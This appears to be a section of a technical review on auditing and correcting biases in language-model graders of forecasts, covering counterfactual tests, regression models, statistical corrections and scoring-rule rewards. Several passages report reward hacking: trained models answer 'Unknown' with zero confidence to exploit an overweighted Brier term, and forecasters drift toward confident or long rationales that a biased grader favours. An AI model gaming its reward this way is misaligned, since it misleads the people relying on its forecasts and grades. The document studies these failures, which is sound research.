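A counterfactual pair, two versions of a forecast that differ only in tone or length, can be enough to measure a grader's bias on that feature. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as systematically different scores for texts that differ only in irrelevant surface features. That definition doesn't work for the stated probability, because changing 60% to 90% changes the forecast itself and should change the grade.

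One solution is to vary the rationale as well. The auditor writes two versions of a problem with a computable answer. The facts imply 60% in one version and 90% in the other, and the auditor writes a correct rationale for each. The auditor then pairs each rationale once with the number it supports and once with the other number. The grades below are invented.

| | States 60% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|
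| Rationale supports 60% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Rationale supports 90% | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Forecasts that match their rationale average 7.25 and the others average 5.75, so this grader does penalize contradictions. Changing the forecast from 60% to 90% lowers the grade by 1 point in the first row and raises it by 2 in the second. Both mismatches are off by 30 percentage points and worsen the expected Brier score by 0.09, so for an unbiased grader the two changes in grade should cancel. Here they average +0.5, a half-point bias toward confident forecasts. An auditor who used only the first rationale would have concluded that the grader is biased against confident forecasts.

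The auditor should repeat the test with forecasts of 40% and 10%. If the grader also favours 10%, it is biased towards forecasts far from 50%. If it favours 40%, it is biased towards higher numbers. The auditor should also test several wordings of the grading prompt, because rewording the same rule changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 points in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

Software can swap a number exactly, but the auditor has to catch phrases such as "slightly better than even" that still imply the old number. Changing tone or length usually takes a language model, which may also change something else. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, a human reviewer checked 100 machine-edited texts and found that the correct label was unchanged in 94. *RATE* (2024) describes how to estimate a feature's effect on a reward model's score when edits make such unintended changes.

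### Separating confidence from accuracy

With many forecasts at many probabilities, a regression can estimate several biases at once:

grade = β₀ + β₁ × accuracy + β₂ × λ(p) + β₃ × |λ(p)| + β₄ × length + noise

Accuracy is the negative of the expected Brier score. The term λ(p) is the log odds of the stated probability, and extremity, |λ(p)|, measures how far that probability is from 50%. Length is the base-2 logarithm of the rationale's word count, so it rises by 1 when the word count doubles. The intercept β₀ sets the general level of the grades. The estimates in the table are invented.

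| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning | If unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁, accuracy | 20 | Improving the expected Brier score by 0.05 adds 1 point | Above 0 |
| β₂, log odds | 0.1 | Stating 90% instead of 10% adds 0.44 points | 0 |
| β₃, extremity | 0.2 | Stating 90% or 10% instead of 50% adds 0.44 points | 0 |
| β₄, length | 0.3 | Doubling the length adds 0.3 points | 0 |

Each coefficient measures the effect of one feature with the others held constant. Together, β₂ and β₃ add 0.66 points to the score of a 90% forecast, and 0.22 points to that of a 10% forecast, relative to an equally accurate forecast of 50%. The sample must include forecasts on both sides of 50%, because above 50% log odds and extremity are the same number, so a regression can't separate their effects.

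The size of a bias in points can mislead, because a grader that uses a narrow range of grades will show small coefficients for everything. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that language-model graders avoid the ends of the scale. Dividing β₃ by β₁ avoids this problem. Here the ratio is 0.01, so one more unit of extremity, such as a step from 50% to 73%, offsets a Brier score that is 0.01 worse. The experiments on reward models did not measure this trade-off between confidence and accuracy.

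The regression has to include accuracy because extreme forecasts are often more accurate. A calibrated forecaster who states p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), on training models to forecast, treats the gap in confidence between right and wrong forecasts as a measure of a forecaster's usefulness. If half of a calibrated forecaster's answers are at 50% and half at 90%, her average confidence is 76% when she is right and 57% when she is wrong.

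Suppose an unbiased grader gives each of these forecasts 10 points minus 20 times its expected Brier score. The 50% forecasts get 5 and the 90% forecasts get 8.2. A regression that omits accuracy would give an extremity coefficient of 3.2/2.2, or about 1.5, and an auditor could mistake good grading for a large bias toward confident forecasts.

Adding Brier scores from resolved questions would not help here. The grades depend only on the stated probability, so extremity predicts them perfectly and the outcomes, which include luck, add nothing to the prediction. The regression would still give a coefficient of zero for accuracy and 1.5 for extremity. To separate the effects of accuracy and extremity, the auditor needs forecasts that are more or less extreme than they should be and a good estimate of their expected score. The mismatched forecasts in the rationale test provide both. With resolved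 questions, the auditor would have to average the outcomes of many similar forecasts, including overconfident and underconfident ones, which again requires the sample sizes calculated above.

### The UK AI Security Institute's model of graders

An ordinary regression treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, although a grader may give out 10s much more reluctantly. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian generalised linear model that drops this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, treats each grade as a reading of a hidden continuous score φ. Nine cutpoints, c₁ to c₉, divide the hidden scale into ten grades, and the data determine how far apart they are:

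ln(P(grade ≤ j) / P(grade > j)) = c_j − φ

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader term is +1 for a language model and −1 for a person, so the difference between the two graders is 2β₁. The model term uses the same coding to distinguish the two language models whose answers the graders score. Suppose β₁ is −0.25, the other terms are zero and the cutpoint between grades 7 and 8 is 1. The person then gives a grade of 8 or more 32% of the time, and the language model 22% of the time.

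A Bayesian analysis gives each coefficient a range of plausible values with probabilities attached. An auditor can use this range to support a claim that a bias is absent. A range that includes zero could also include a large bias, so Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing in advance a band of effects too small to matter, for example −0.18 to 0.18 on the hidden scale. The auditor can call two graders equivalent if the whole range lies inside that band.

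Extra terms in the statistical model can measure whether a grader favours answers from its own model family or, when it chooses between two answers, how much a difference in length shifts its choice. With several graders, the model estimates each one's strictness together with the average for its group, which helps when some of them have graded only a few texts. The model can also separate bias from noise. In one example, agreement among the graders looked poor but rose substantially after the team adjusted for each grader's average strictness.

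All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated grades and follow a fictional researcher called Florence, so the paper does not estimate the bias of any real grader. In Florence's simulated data, language models grade more strictly than people and prefer longer answers. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents the same framework, again with simulated examples.

Florence also uses human grades as her standard, so β₁ measures how far a grader differs from people, not from the truth. An audit of forecasts would instead put accuracy, log odds, extremity and length into φ. The results would depend on the accuracy figures, and a Bayesian model can't make up for having too few resolved questions.

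*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fits a related model to real grades, though the grades are for chatbot answers rather than forecasts. It estimates a coefficient of 0.41 for GPT-4's bias towards models from its own developer. If that coefficient adds directly to the log odds of a choice, GPT-4 would pick the answer from its own developer's model about 60% of the time when two answers were equally good. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

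## How far can the bias be corrected?

Once an audit has measured a grader's bias, the obvious correction is to subtract it from the grades. How well this works depends on how the grades are used. Estimating what share of a model's forecasts are sound requires only an accurate average, so errors on individual forecasts can cancel out. Choosing between two forecasts of AGI requires each grade to be accurate. Training a forecaster on the grades requires them to stay accurate as the forecaster changes in response to them. Nobody appears to have tested these corrections on forecast graders, so the evidence for all three uses is indirect. It comes from graders of chatbot answers and maths solutions, and from models' own estimates.

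### Correcting a reported average

Suppose an LLM judge marks each forecast's rationale as sound or unsound. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of sound rationales that it passes. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of unsound ones that it fails. If θ is the true share of sound rationales, the judge's pass rate p will on average be

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 90% of sound rationales and 30% of unsound ones. If half the rationales are sound, it reports 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

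θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5, which is the true share. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

The direction of the error depends on how good the forecasts are. This judge would report a true share of 10% as 36% and a true share of 90% as 84%. It would overrate forecasters whose true share is below 75%, underrate those above it, and shrink the differences between them to 60% of their true size.

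Grading more forecasts narrows the interval around the uncorrected figure but doesn't remove the bias. With 1,000 graded rationales, the usual 95% interval around 60% runs from 57% to 63%, which excludes the true 50%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of this judge, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true figure except at a few values of θ, while corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

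### Labels can be worth more without the judge

Someone has to label a sample of rationales to find the judge's error rates, and a small sample gives uncertain rates. If the judge grades n rationales, and people label m₁ sound and m₀ unsound ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

The first term becomes negligible if the judge grades enough rationales, which takes little compute. The other two shrink only with more labels. The denominator is 0.36 for this judge, and dividing by it nearly triples the variance.

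With 100 labels of each kind and unlimited grading by the judge, a corrected estimate near 50% has a margin of error of 8.9 percentage points. If those 200 labels came from a random sample of the forecasts, their plain average would have a margin of only 6.9 points, so using the judge would make the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the items are good, both rates must be at least 85.4%. The threshold is higher when most items are good or most are bad. None of seven judges reached it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini reached it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

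A different correction, prediction-powered inference, uses the same labels more efficiently. It takes the judge's average over all the forecasts and adds the average error found on the labelled ones:

estimate = mean grade of all forecasts + mean of (label − grade) on labelled forecasts

This also works for marks out of ten. If a grader's marks average 7.2 over 10,000 forecasts, and experts' marks on a labelled sample average 0.6 lower than the grader's, the corrected average is 6.6. The table compares the methods in the pass/fail example, using the formulas above.

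| Use of 200 random labels | Margin of error around 50% |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |

The gain depends on how closely the grades follow the labels. If grades and labels are equally spread out, this simple version of prediction-powered inference has a lower error than the labels alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. The judge of scientific proposals in the CUSP benchmark had a correlation of 0.34 with human grades, so adding its grades in this way would increase the error.

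### When the error rates don't transfer

New forecasts may differ from the labelled ones. Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound rationales and 30% of unsound ones. In a labelled set where half the rationales are sound, it passes 60%, which is 10 points too high. In a new set where only 20% are sound, it passes 42%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10 points measured on the old set and reports 32%. The sensitivity and specificity formula gives the correct 20%, because the judge's pass rates for sound and unsound rationales have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason, despite its wider margin of error.

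Neither method works if the judge's error rates change, and confidence bias would change them. Suppose the judge fails 90% of unsound rationales that sound cautious but only 50% of those that sound sure. Auditors who labelled an equal mix of the two would measure a specificity of 0.7. Suppose the judge then grades two forecasters, one cautious and one assertive, whose rationales are each sound half the time.

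| Forecaster | True share sound | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with the shared rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Assertive | 50% | 70% | 67% |

The correction widens the false gap between the two forecasters from 20 points to 33. Dividing by 0.6 restores real differences to their proper size, but it also enlarges differences caused by bias. Using a separate specificity for each style would give both forecasters 50%, but this requires enough labels for each style. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work divide the items by features such as length.

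Forecasts about distant events can't yet be checked against outcomes, so the labels used to correct a judge's scores have to come from experts or from other questions that have already resolved. If experts supply the labels, the corrected figure estimates only the share of forecasts that those experts would pass. Resolved questions avoid this problem, but a judge's error rates on forecasts of quarterly earnings may not be the same as its error rates on forecasts about AGI in 2040.

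Even a perfectly corrected average is little help in judging any one forecast. In the original example, 45 of every 60 rationales that the judge passes are sound, so every rationale that passes has the same 75% chance of being sound.

### Subtracting a trend from each grade

To correct grades one at a time, an auditor can estimate how much of each grade comes from an irrelevant feature. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, do this for reward models that favour long answers. They assume that the reward r for an answer x is the sum of its true quality and a bias that depends only on its length c:

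r(x) = quality(x) + bias(c)

If long and short answers are equally good on average, any trend in the rewards as length increases must be bias. Software estimates this trend by local regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the rewards of answers with similar lengths, giving more weight to the closest ones and less to outliers. The height of the line at that length is the expected reward, r̂(c), and the software subtracts it:

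corrected reward = r(x) − r̂(c)

A 900-word answer therefore gets credit only for scoring higher than other answers of about 900 words. The method needs no labels and no access to the reward model's internals, unlike the projection that removes hedging from hidden states.

Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models. It reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02 and raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.0. Simply deducting a fixed amount per character raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

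But zero correlation between score and length isn't always the right target. On RewardBench, the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time, so a good grader should slightly favour short answers there. Huang and colleagues multiplied the trend by a constant before subtracting it, and accuracy was highest when the constant was 1.4. If users had asked for detailed answers, the best constant might have been well below 1. Choosing the constant therefore requires labelled data, even though the correction itself does not.

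For stated probability, the assumption behind the method fails badly, because a calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts deserve higher grades than her 50% forecasts. The unbiased grader in the audit example gave her 50% forecasts an average of 5 points and her 90% forecasts an average of 8.2. If confidence bias adds half a point at 90%, the averages become 5 and 8.7. Local regression on the stated probability would estimate these averages and subtract them, leaving both groups with an average of 0. This would remove the half point of bias, but also the 3.2 points that the forecaster had earned by telling likely events from unlikely ones.

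A usable version would subtract only the undeserved part:

bias(p) = average grade at p − average deserved grade at p

At 90%, that is 8.7 − 8.2 = 0.5. The deserved average must come from problems with computable probabilities or from a large number of resolved questions, the same standards an audit needs. The method would also work poorly for rare events, because it requires many examples near every value and few data sets contain many forecasts near 0.1%. A smooth curve fitted mostly to forecasts between 5% and 95% would provide little information about the grades for catastrophic risks.

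### Asking for several estimates

A grader that relies on its own probability might do better if that probability were less biased. One proposed remedy is to ask the model for several weighted estimates and take their weighted average. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compares this with asking for a single number. The preprint tests models' own judgements, so its results apply only indirectly to grading.

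The main study covered six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The multi-estimate prompt asked for five estimates. Five experiments tested for hindsight bias, neglect of base rates, preference for defaults, the influence of irrelevant numbers, and rating a combination of events as likelier than one of its parts. Jhang published 45 tests in advance, though some concerned the ordinary single answers and did not compare formats. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in a definite direction, and only one of those effects was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful.

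One prompt stated that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error of the open model gpt-oss-120b by about 10 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

Other effects also varied by model. On a scale where 0 means ignoring a random number and 1 means moving fully with it, the influence of random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. These two changes are descriptive and were not among the 45 tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its higher reasoning setting, had a reverse hindsight effect. When told what had happened and asked to estimate its earlier probability, it answered about 4 points lower than without that information. With five estimates, the difference shrank to about half a point.

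In a follow-up, Jhang gave four open and commercial models problems with computable answers. Some required updating a base rate on new evidence. Others described the same facts in terms of either success or failure, which should not affect the answer. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Prompt | Error in updating | Error in framing problems | Gap between success and failure wording |
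|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Compared with a single answer, weighted estimates made framing errors much smaller but doubled the error in updating. When Jhang averaged the same set of weighted estimates with and without the weights, the errors differed by less than 0.1 points. The larger updating error must therefore have arisen because asking for weights changed the estimates that the models wrote down.

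The prompt asking for step-by-step arithmetic beat all the others, but it works because these problems contain all the numbers needed. A grader can use it to check whether a rationale's own figures imply its stated probability, but not to work out the chance of AGI by 2040.

### A calibrated reward for training

Corrections used in training have to keep working as the text being graded changes. PPO-M and PPO-C, which correct for reward models that favour high confidence scores, lowered stated confidence but mostly failed to make it more informative. A newer approach starts with a typed decision model, whose output is already a probability, and calibrates that probability against labelled answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this approach on maths problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, using a judge that their company, FuturixAI, built.

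The judge reads a problem and a solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the right answer. Software asks the question twice with the options in opposite orders and averages the results to remove any preference for the first option. It then applies Platt scaling, the straight-line correction in log odds:

λ(reward) = 1.036 × λ(p) − 0.556

The correction turns a raw 50% into 36% and a raw 90% into 85%. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted its two constants before training and left them unchanged.

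The method is described as needing about a hundred labels, but that figure comes from tests on fixed sets of answers. On a mixture of maths, science, coding and other questions, the judge's Brier score was 0.184 with 100 labels and 0.179 with 1,600. For the reward used in training, the constants were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers.

Each run trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Only the reward differed between runs. The "ordinary judge" is the language model underlying the decision model, and its reward is computed from its word probabilities and calibrated on the same labels.

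| Reward | Accuracy on 500 maths problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward worked as well in training as the answer key. It also stayed fairly well calibrated as the model's answers changed, with a calibration error of 0.074 compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Throughout training, its average was 4 to 6 points below the true share of correct answers. An average that rose further and further above the true share would have suggested that the model was learning to fool the judge.

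Better calibration did not clearly produce a better model. The model trained with the better-calibrated reward scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the ordinary judge, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one run. One reason the gain was not clearer is that in 57% of the groups that GRPO compared, the eight attempts were all right or all wrong, so ranking right answers above wrong ones more reliably made no difference in those groups.

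The calibration weakened when the problems became harder. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28%, but only 17% were correct. The labelled answers used for calibration had been right 36% of the time, and a fixed shift in log odds works well only when the success rate is similar. Prediction-powered inference fails for the same reason when the share of good forecasts changes. Accuracy on the test problems in that run rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance. The maths calibration also transferred poorly to computer code, where the error was 0.142. Refitting with 100 labelled code answers reduced it to 0.090.

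A forecast of 60% is neither right nor wrong, so the closest equivalent to asking a judge "is the answer correct?" is asking whether the event will happen. If the judge's calibrated probability replaced the outcome in the Brier score, training would teach the forecaster to reproduce that probability. A judge that gave every question the same base rate would be perfectly calibrated, and the forecaster would learn to repeat that base rate.

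### Why training finds the bias that is left

Early in training, some attempts at a question are much better than others, and a slightly biased grader still ranks most of them correctly. As the model improves, its attempts become more alike in quality, and bias and noise account for more of the difference in their grades. The noise averages out, but the bias always favours the same feature, so training keeps reinforcing that feature.

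A short calculation shows how strong this push can become. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If training ran until nothing more could be gained, the probability of each text y would be

P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) × e^(reward(y)/β)

The table covers a case in which two versions of a forecast are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the grader gives the more assertive one a slightly higher reward. It shows the odds in favour of that version after training.

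| Extra reward on a 0–1 scale | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

Agnihotri and Kapoor set β to 0.001. Their 100 training steps probably stopped far short of the limit this sets, but longer training would come closer to it. An audit could easily miss a bias of 0.01. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the audit would need about 800 pairs of grades for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

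The harm from a leftover bias also depends on whether anything in the reward opposes it. If a bonus of L times the stated probability is added to a Brier reward, the forecast with the highest expected reward is too high by L/2, because the Brier penalty grows as the forecast moves away from the forecaster's belief. Cutting L from 0.2 to 0.02 therefore reduces the exaggeration from 10 percentage points to 1. The Brier penalty doesn't limit the length of a rationale, however. If each doubling of length earns 0.3 points, removing 90% of the bias still leaves 0.03 points per doubling, and only the penalty for changing the model or a limit on length would stop the growth.

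Huang and colleagues found that answers grew longer when they trained chatbots on preferences chosen by a reward model. With the original rewards, the average answer from Gemma 2 9B grew from 1,521 to 2,365 characters. When they subtracted the length trend from the rewards, it grew to 1,798. Llama 3 8B's answers grew by 22% with the original rewards and became 5% shorter with the corrected ones. The corrected rewards also produced better answers, as judged by GPT-4 with an adjustment for length. Both chatbots still lost accuracy on a set of eight standard benchmarks, though less than with the original rewards.

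Answers can get longer during training without the model exploiting the grader. In the maths experiment, training with the calibrated reward lengthened the average solution from 837 to 1,056 tokens (words or word fragments). Training with the answer key lengthened it to 1,049, so the extra length probably helped the model solve problems. If a forecaster's rationales about AGI in 2040 grew by a quarter during training, there would be no answer key to check whether its forecasts had improved.

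## Does scoring against real outcomes remove the problem?

When a forecasting question has already resolved, a developer can replace the language-model grader with a proper scoring rule. The reward then depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so a confident tone or a long rationale does not increase it.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B in this way on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026). The model read summaries of articles from before a cutoff date, reasoned and stated a probability. When the reward was the Brier score, the model's average Brier score on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. Always stating 28.5%, the share of these events that happened, would score 0.204. This is direct evidence about forecasts, but only for questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days.

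Outcomes can also train a model to look for evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to search dated news articles and forecast the same event on several dates, so that 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks. After training, the agent's Brier score on 230 later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that reaches 2 because it adds up the errors for every possible answer. Swapping evidence between the original and trained models showed that training had improved both the searches and the probabilities.

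### Joining correctness with a Brier term

A yes/no question fixes the event, but an open question asks the forecaster to name an answer, such as the winner of an election, and to say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward for this case, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Let o be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence:

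Reward = o − (c − o)²

If an answer has a probability q of being right, the best confidence to state is q, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

q − q(1 − q) = q²

This rises with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The log score does not work here because an answer with an even chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

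Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general-knowledge questions, removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The last two columns give averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
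| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the reward is for correctness only, the calibration error equals the error rate, which suggests that the model's stated confidence was near 100% almost every time. RLCR also raised the AUC, so the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. PPO-M and PPO-C, which used a reward model instead of an answer key, barely changed the AUC.

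These questions had known answers, so they give only indirect evidence about forecasts, but the same reward can easily be used for forecasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a forecasting prompt that describes this reward lowered by one point. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. On medical cases, a model trained to list three diagnoses averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a single-answer model. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

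### When giving up on hard questions pays

RLCR works only if the Brier term isn't too heavy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study any reward that pays f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that honest confidence is optimal and a better answer never earns less, on average, exactly when

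f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1

f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

The equation ensures that a model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. The last condition requires a correct answer to score at least as high as a wrong one when the model states almost no confidence in either.

If the Brier term in RLCR is multiplied by k, a correct answer with 0% confidence scores f(0) = 1 − k and a wrong one scores g(0) = 0, so k can't exceed 1 without making the wrong answer score higher. RLCR uses k = 1, which is exactly the limit. If k is 2, an honest attempt with a 25% chance of success has an expected score of 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = −0.125. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model scores higher by giving up on every question where its chance of success is below 50%.

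Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards and measured its accuracy on general-knowledge questions of three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term doubled (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
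| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Models trained with exploitable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But an exploitable reward doesn't always do harm. Doubling the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths problems, but cut it to nearly zero on a harder set.

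If the reward were the Brier score alone, a forecaster asked an open question, such as when AGI will arrive, could answer "1950" with 0% confidence and get a perfect score. A forecaster can't do this with a yes/no question, because the question fixes the event.

### Five rules with the same ideal answer

Turtel and colleagues also compared five proper scoring rules as rewards, using the same model, questions and number of training steps. Under all five, the model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. Beta(2,8) gives extra weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The AUC here compares the probabilities given to events that happened with those given to events that did not.

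| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The forecasters differ because training compares a few sampled forecasts at a time. For each question, the model makes eight attempts, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average:

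advantage = score of this attempt − average score of the group

Suppose an event has a true chance of 10% and the forecasts from three attempts are 2%, 10% and 30%. The table shows each attempt's advantage; a higher score is better.

| Stated | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Brier, on average | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't | Log, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.207 | +0.033 | +0.009 | −1.44 | +0.14 | −0.017 |
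| 10% | −0.057 | +0.023 | +0.015 | +0.17 | +0.06 | +0.067 |
| 30% | +0.263 | −0.057 | −0.025 | +1.27 | −0.20 | −0.049 |

The Brier score and the log score both favour a forecast of 10% the most. But on average, training with the Brier score also makes forecasts of 2% more common, while training with the log score makes them less common. With unlimited training, both forecasters would reach 10%, but Turtel and colleagues stopped after 200 steps.

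Each of the five rules had only one training run, so some of the differences may be luck. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the log score and three with the Brier score, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.165 against 0.166). The difference was clearer in a statistical breakdown of the errors, where the Brier-trained models' forecasts carried more information about the outcomes but also had more bias and noise.

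One common training step can make even a proper scoring rule reward exaggeration. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, this changes the probability that training aims for:

target(k) ∝ q(k)/σ(k)

Here q(k) is the true chance of outcome k, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the attempts' scores if k occurs. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10% and the attempts cluster around 10%. Their Brier scores then vary about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by σ(k) removes that difference, so the target falls from 10% to about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). As the forecasts move down, the target falls further. Ye and colleagues confirmed that the division made Brier scores worse, though it hardly changed how often the model gave the highest probability to the outcome that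 occurred. Like Turtel and colleagues, they left the division out of their main training.

### The same forecasts ranked in opposite orders

A proper score can still miss important errors if it covers only part of the forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 29 models for five quantiles of a future quantity, from 10% to 90%. They scored the whole forecast with the CRPS. They also derived the probability that the quantity would exceed a threshold and scored that with the Brier score. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy and general capability, as measured by Epoch AI's index. A positive number means more capable models did better.

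| Quantity | CRPS | Brier score at one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Four quantities in a strategy game | −0.51 | +0.50 |
| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.40 | +0.28 to +0.55, depending on the threshold |

The reversal appeared only at long horizons. For all six quantities in the game, the correlation with the CRPS was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, with a 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02.

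The difference comes from the upper tail. Stronger models were quicker to spot accelerating growth and raised their 90% quantile accordingly, but left the 10% quantile where it was. If growth then stopped, the outcome fell far below the upper quantile. For a 90% quantile u and an outcome x, the part of the loss due to that quantile is

0.9 × (x − u) if x is above u, and 0.1 × (u − x) if x is below it

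Suppose two models have 90% quantiles of 2,000 and 20,000 measles cases, and the outcome is 1,000. Under quantile loss, the first model loses 100 points and the second loses 1,900. On the question "Will there be more than 500 cases?", the second model might well get the better Brier score because its tail is higher. Neither model can lose more than 1 point on that question.

Merrill and colleagues traced the effect to accelerating growth that may break. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before an intervention, and +0.61 in series with straight-line growth and similar crashes. They chose their examples from COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because the growth had broken. That selection could exaggerate the problem, but the measles data cover all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962.

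The stronger models' forecasts were better in some respects. In the measles data, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles on average, so the quantiles were usually too low, but the stronger models came closer to 90%. They scored worse on the CRPS because their overshoots were so large. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that Brazil's hyperinflation might end, then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. Scoring the logarithms, as Qin and Andriushchenko do, would shrink such errors and might change the ranking.

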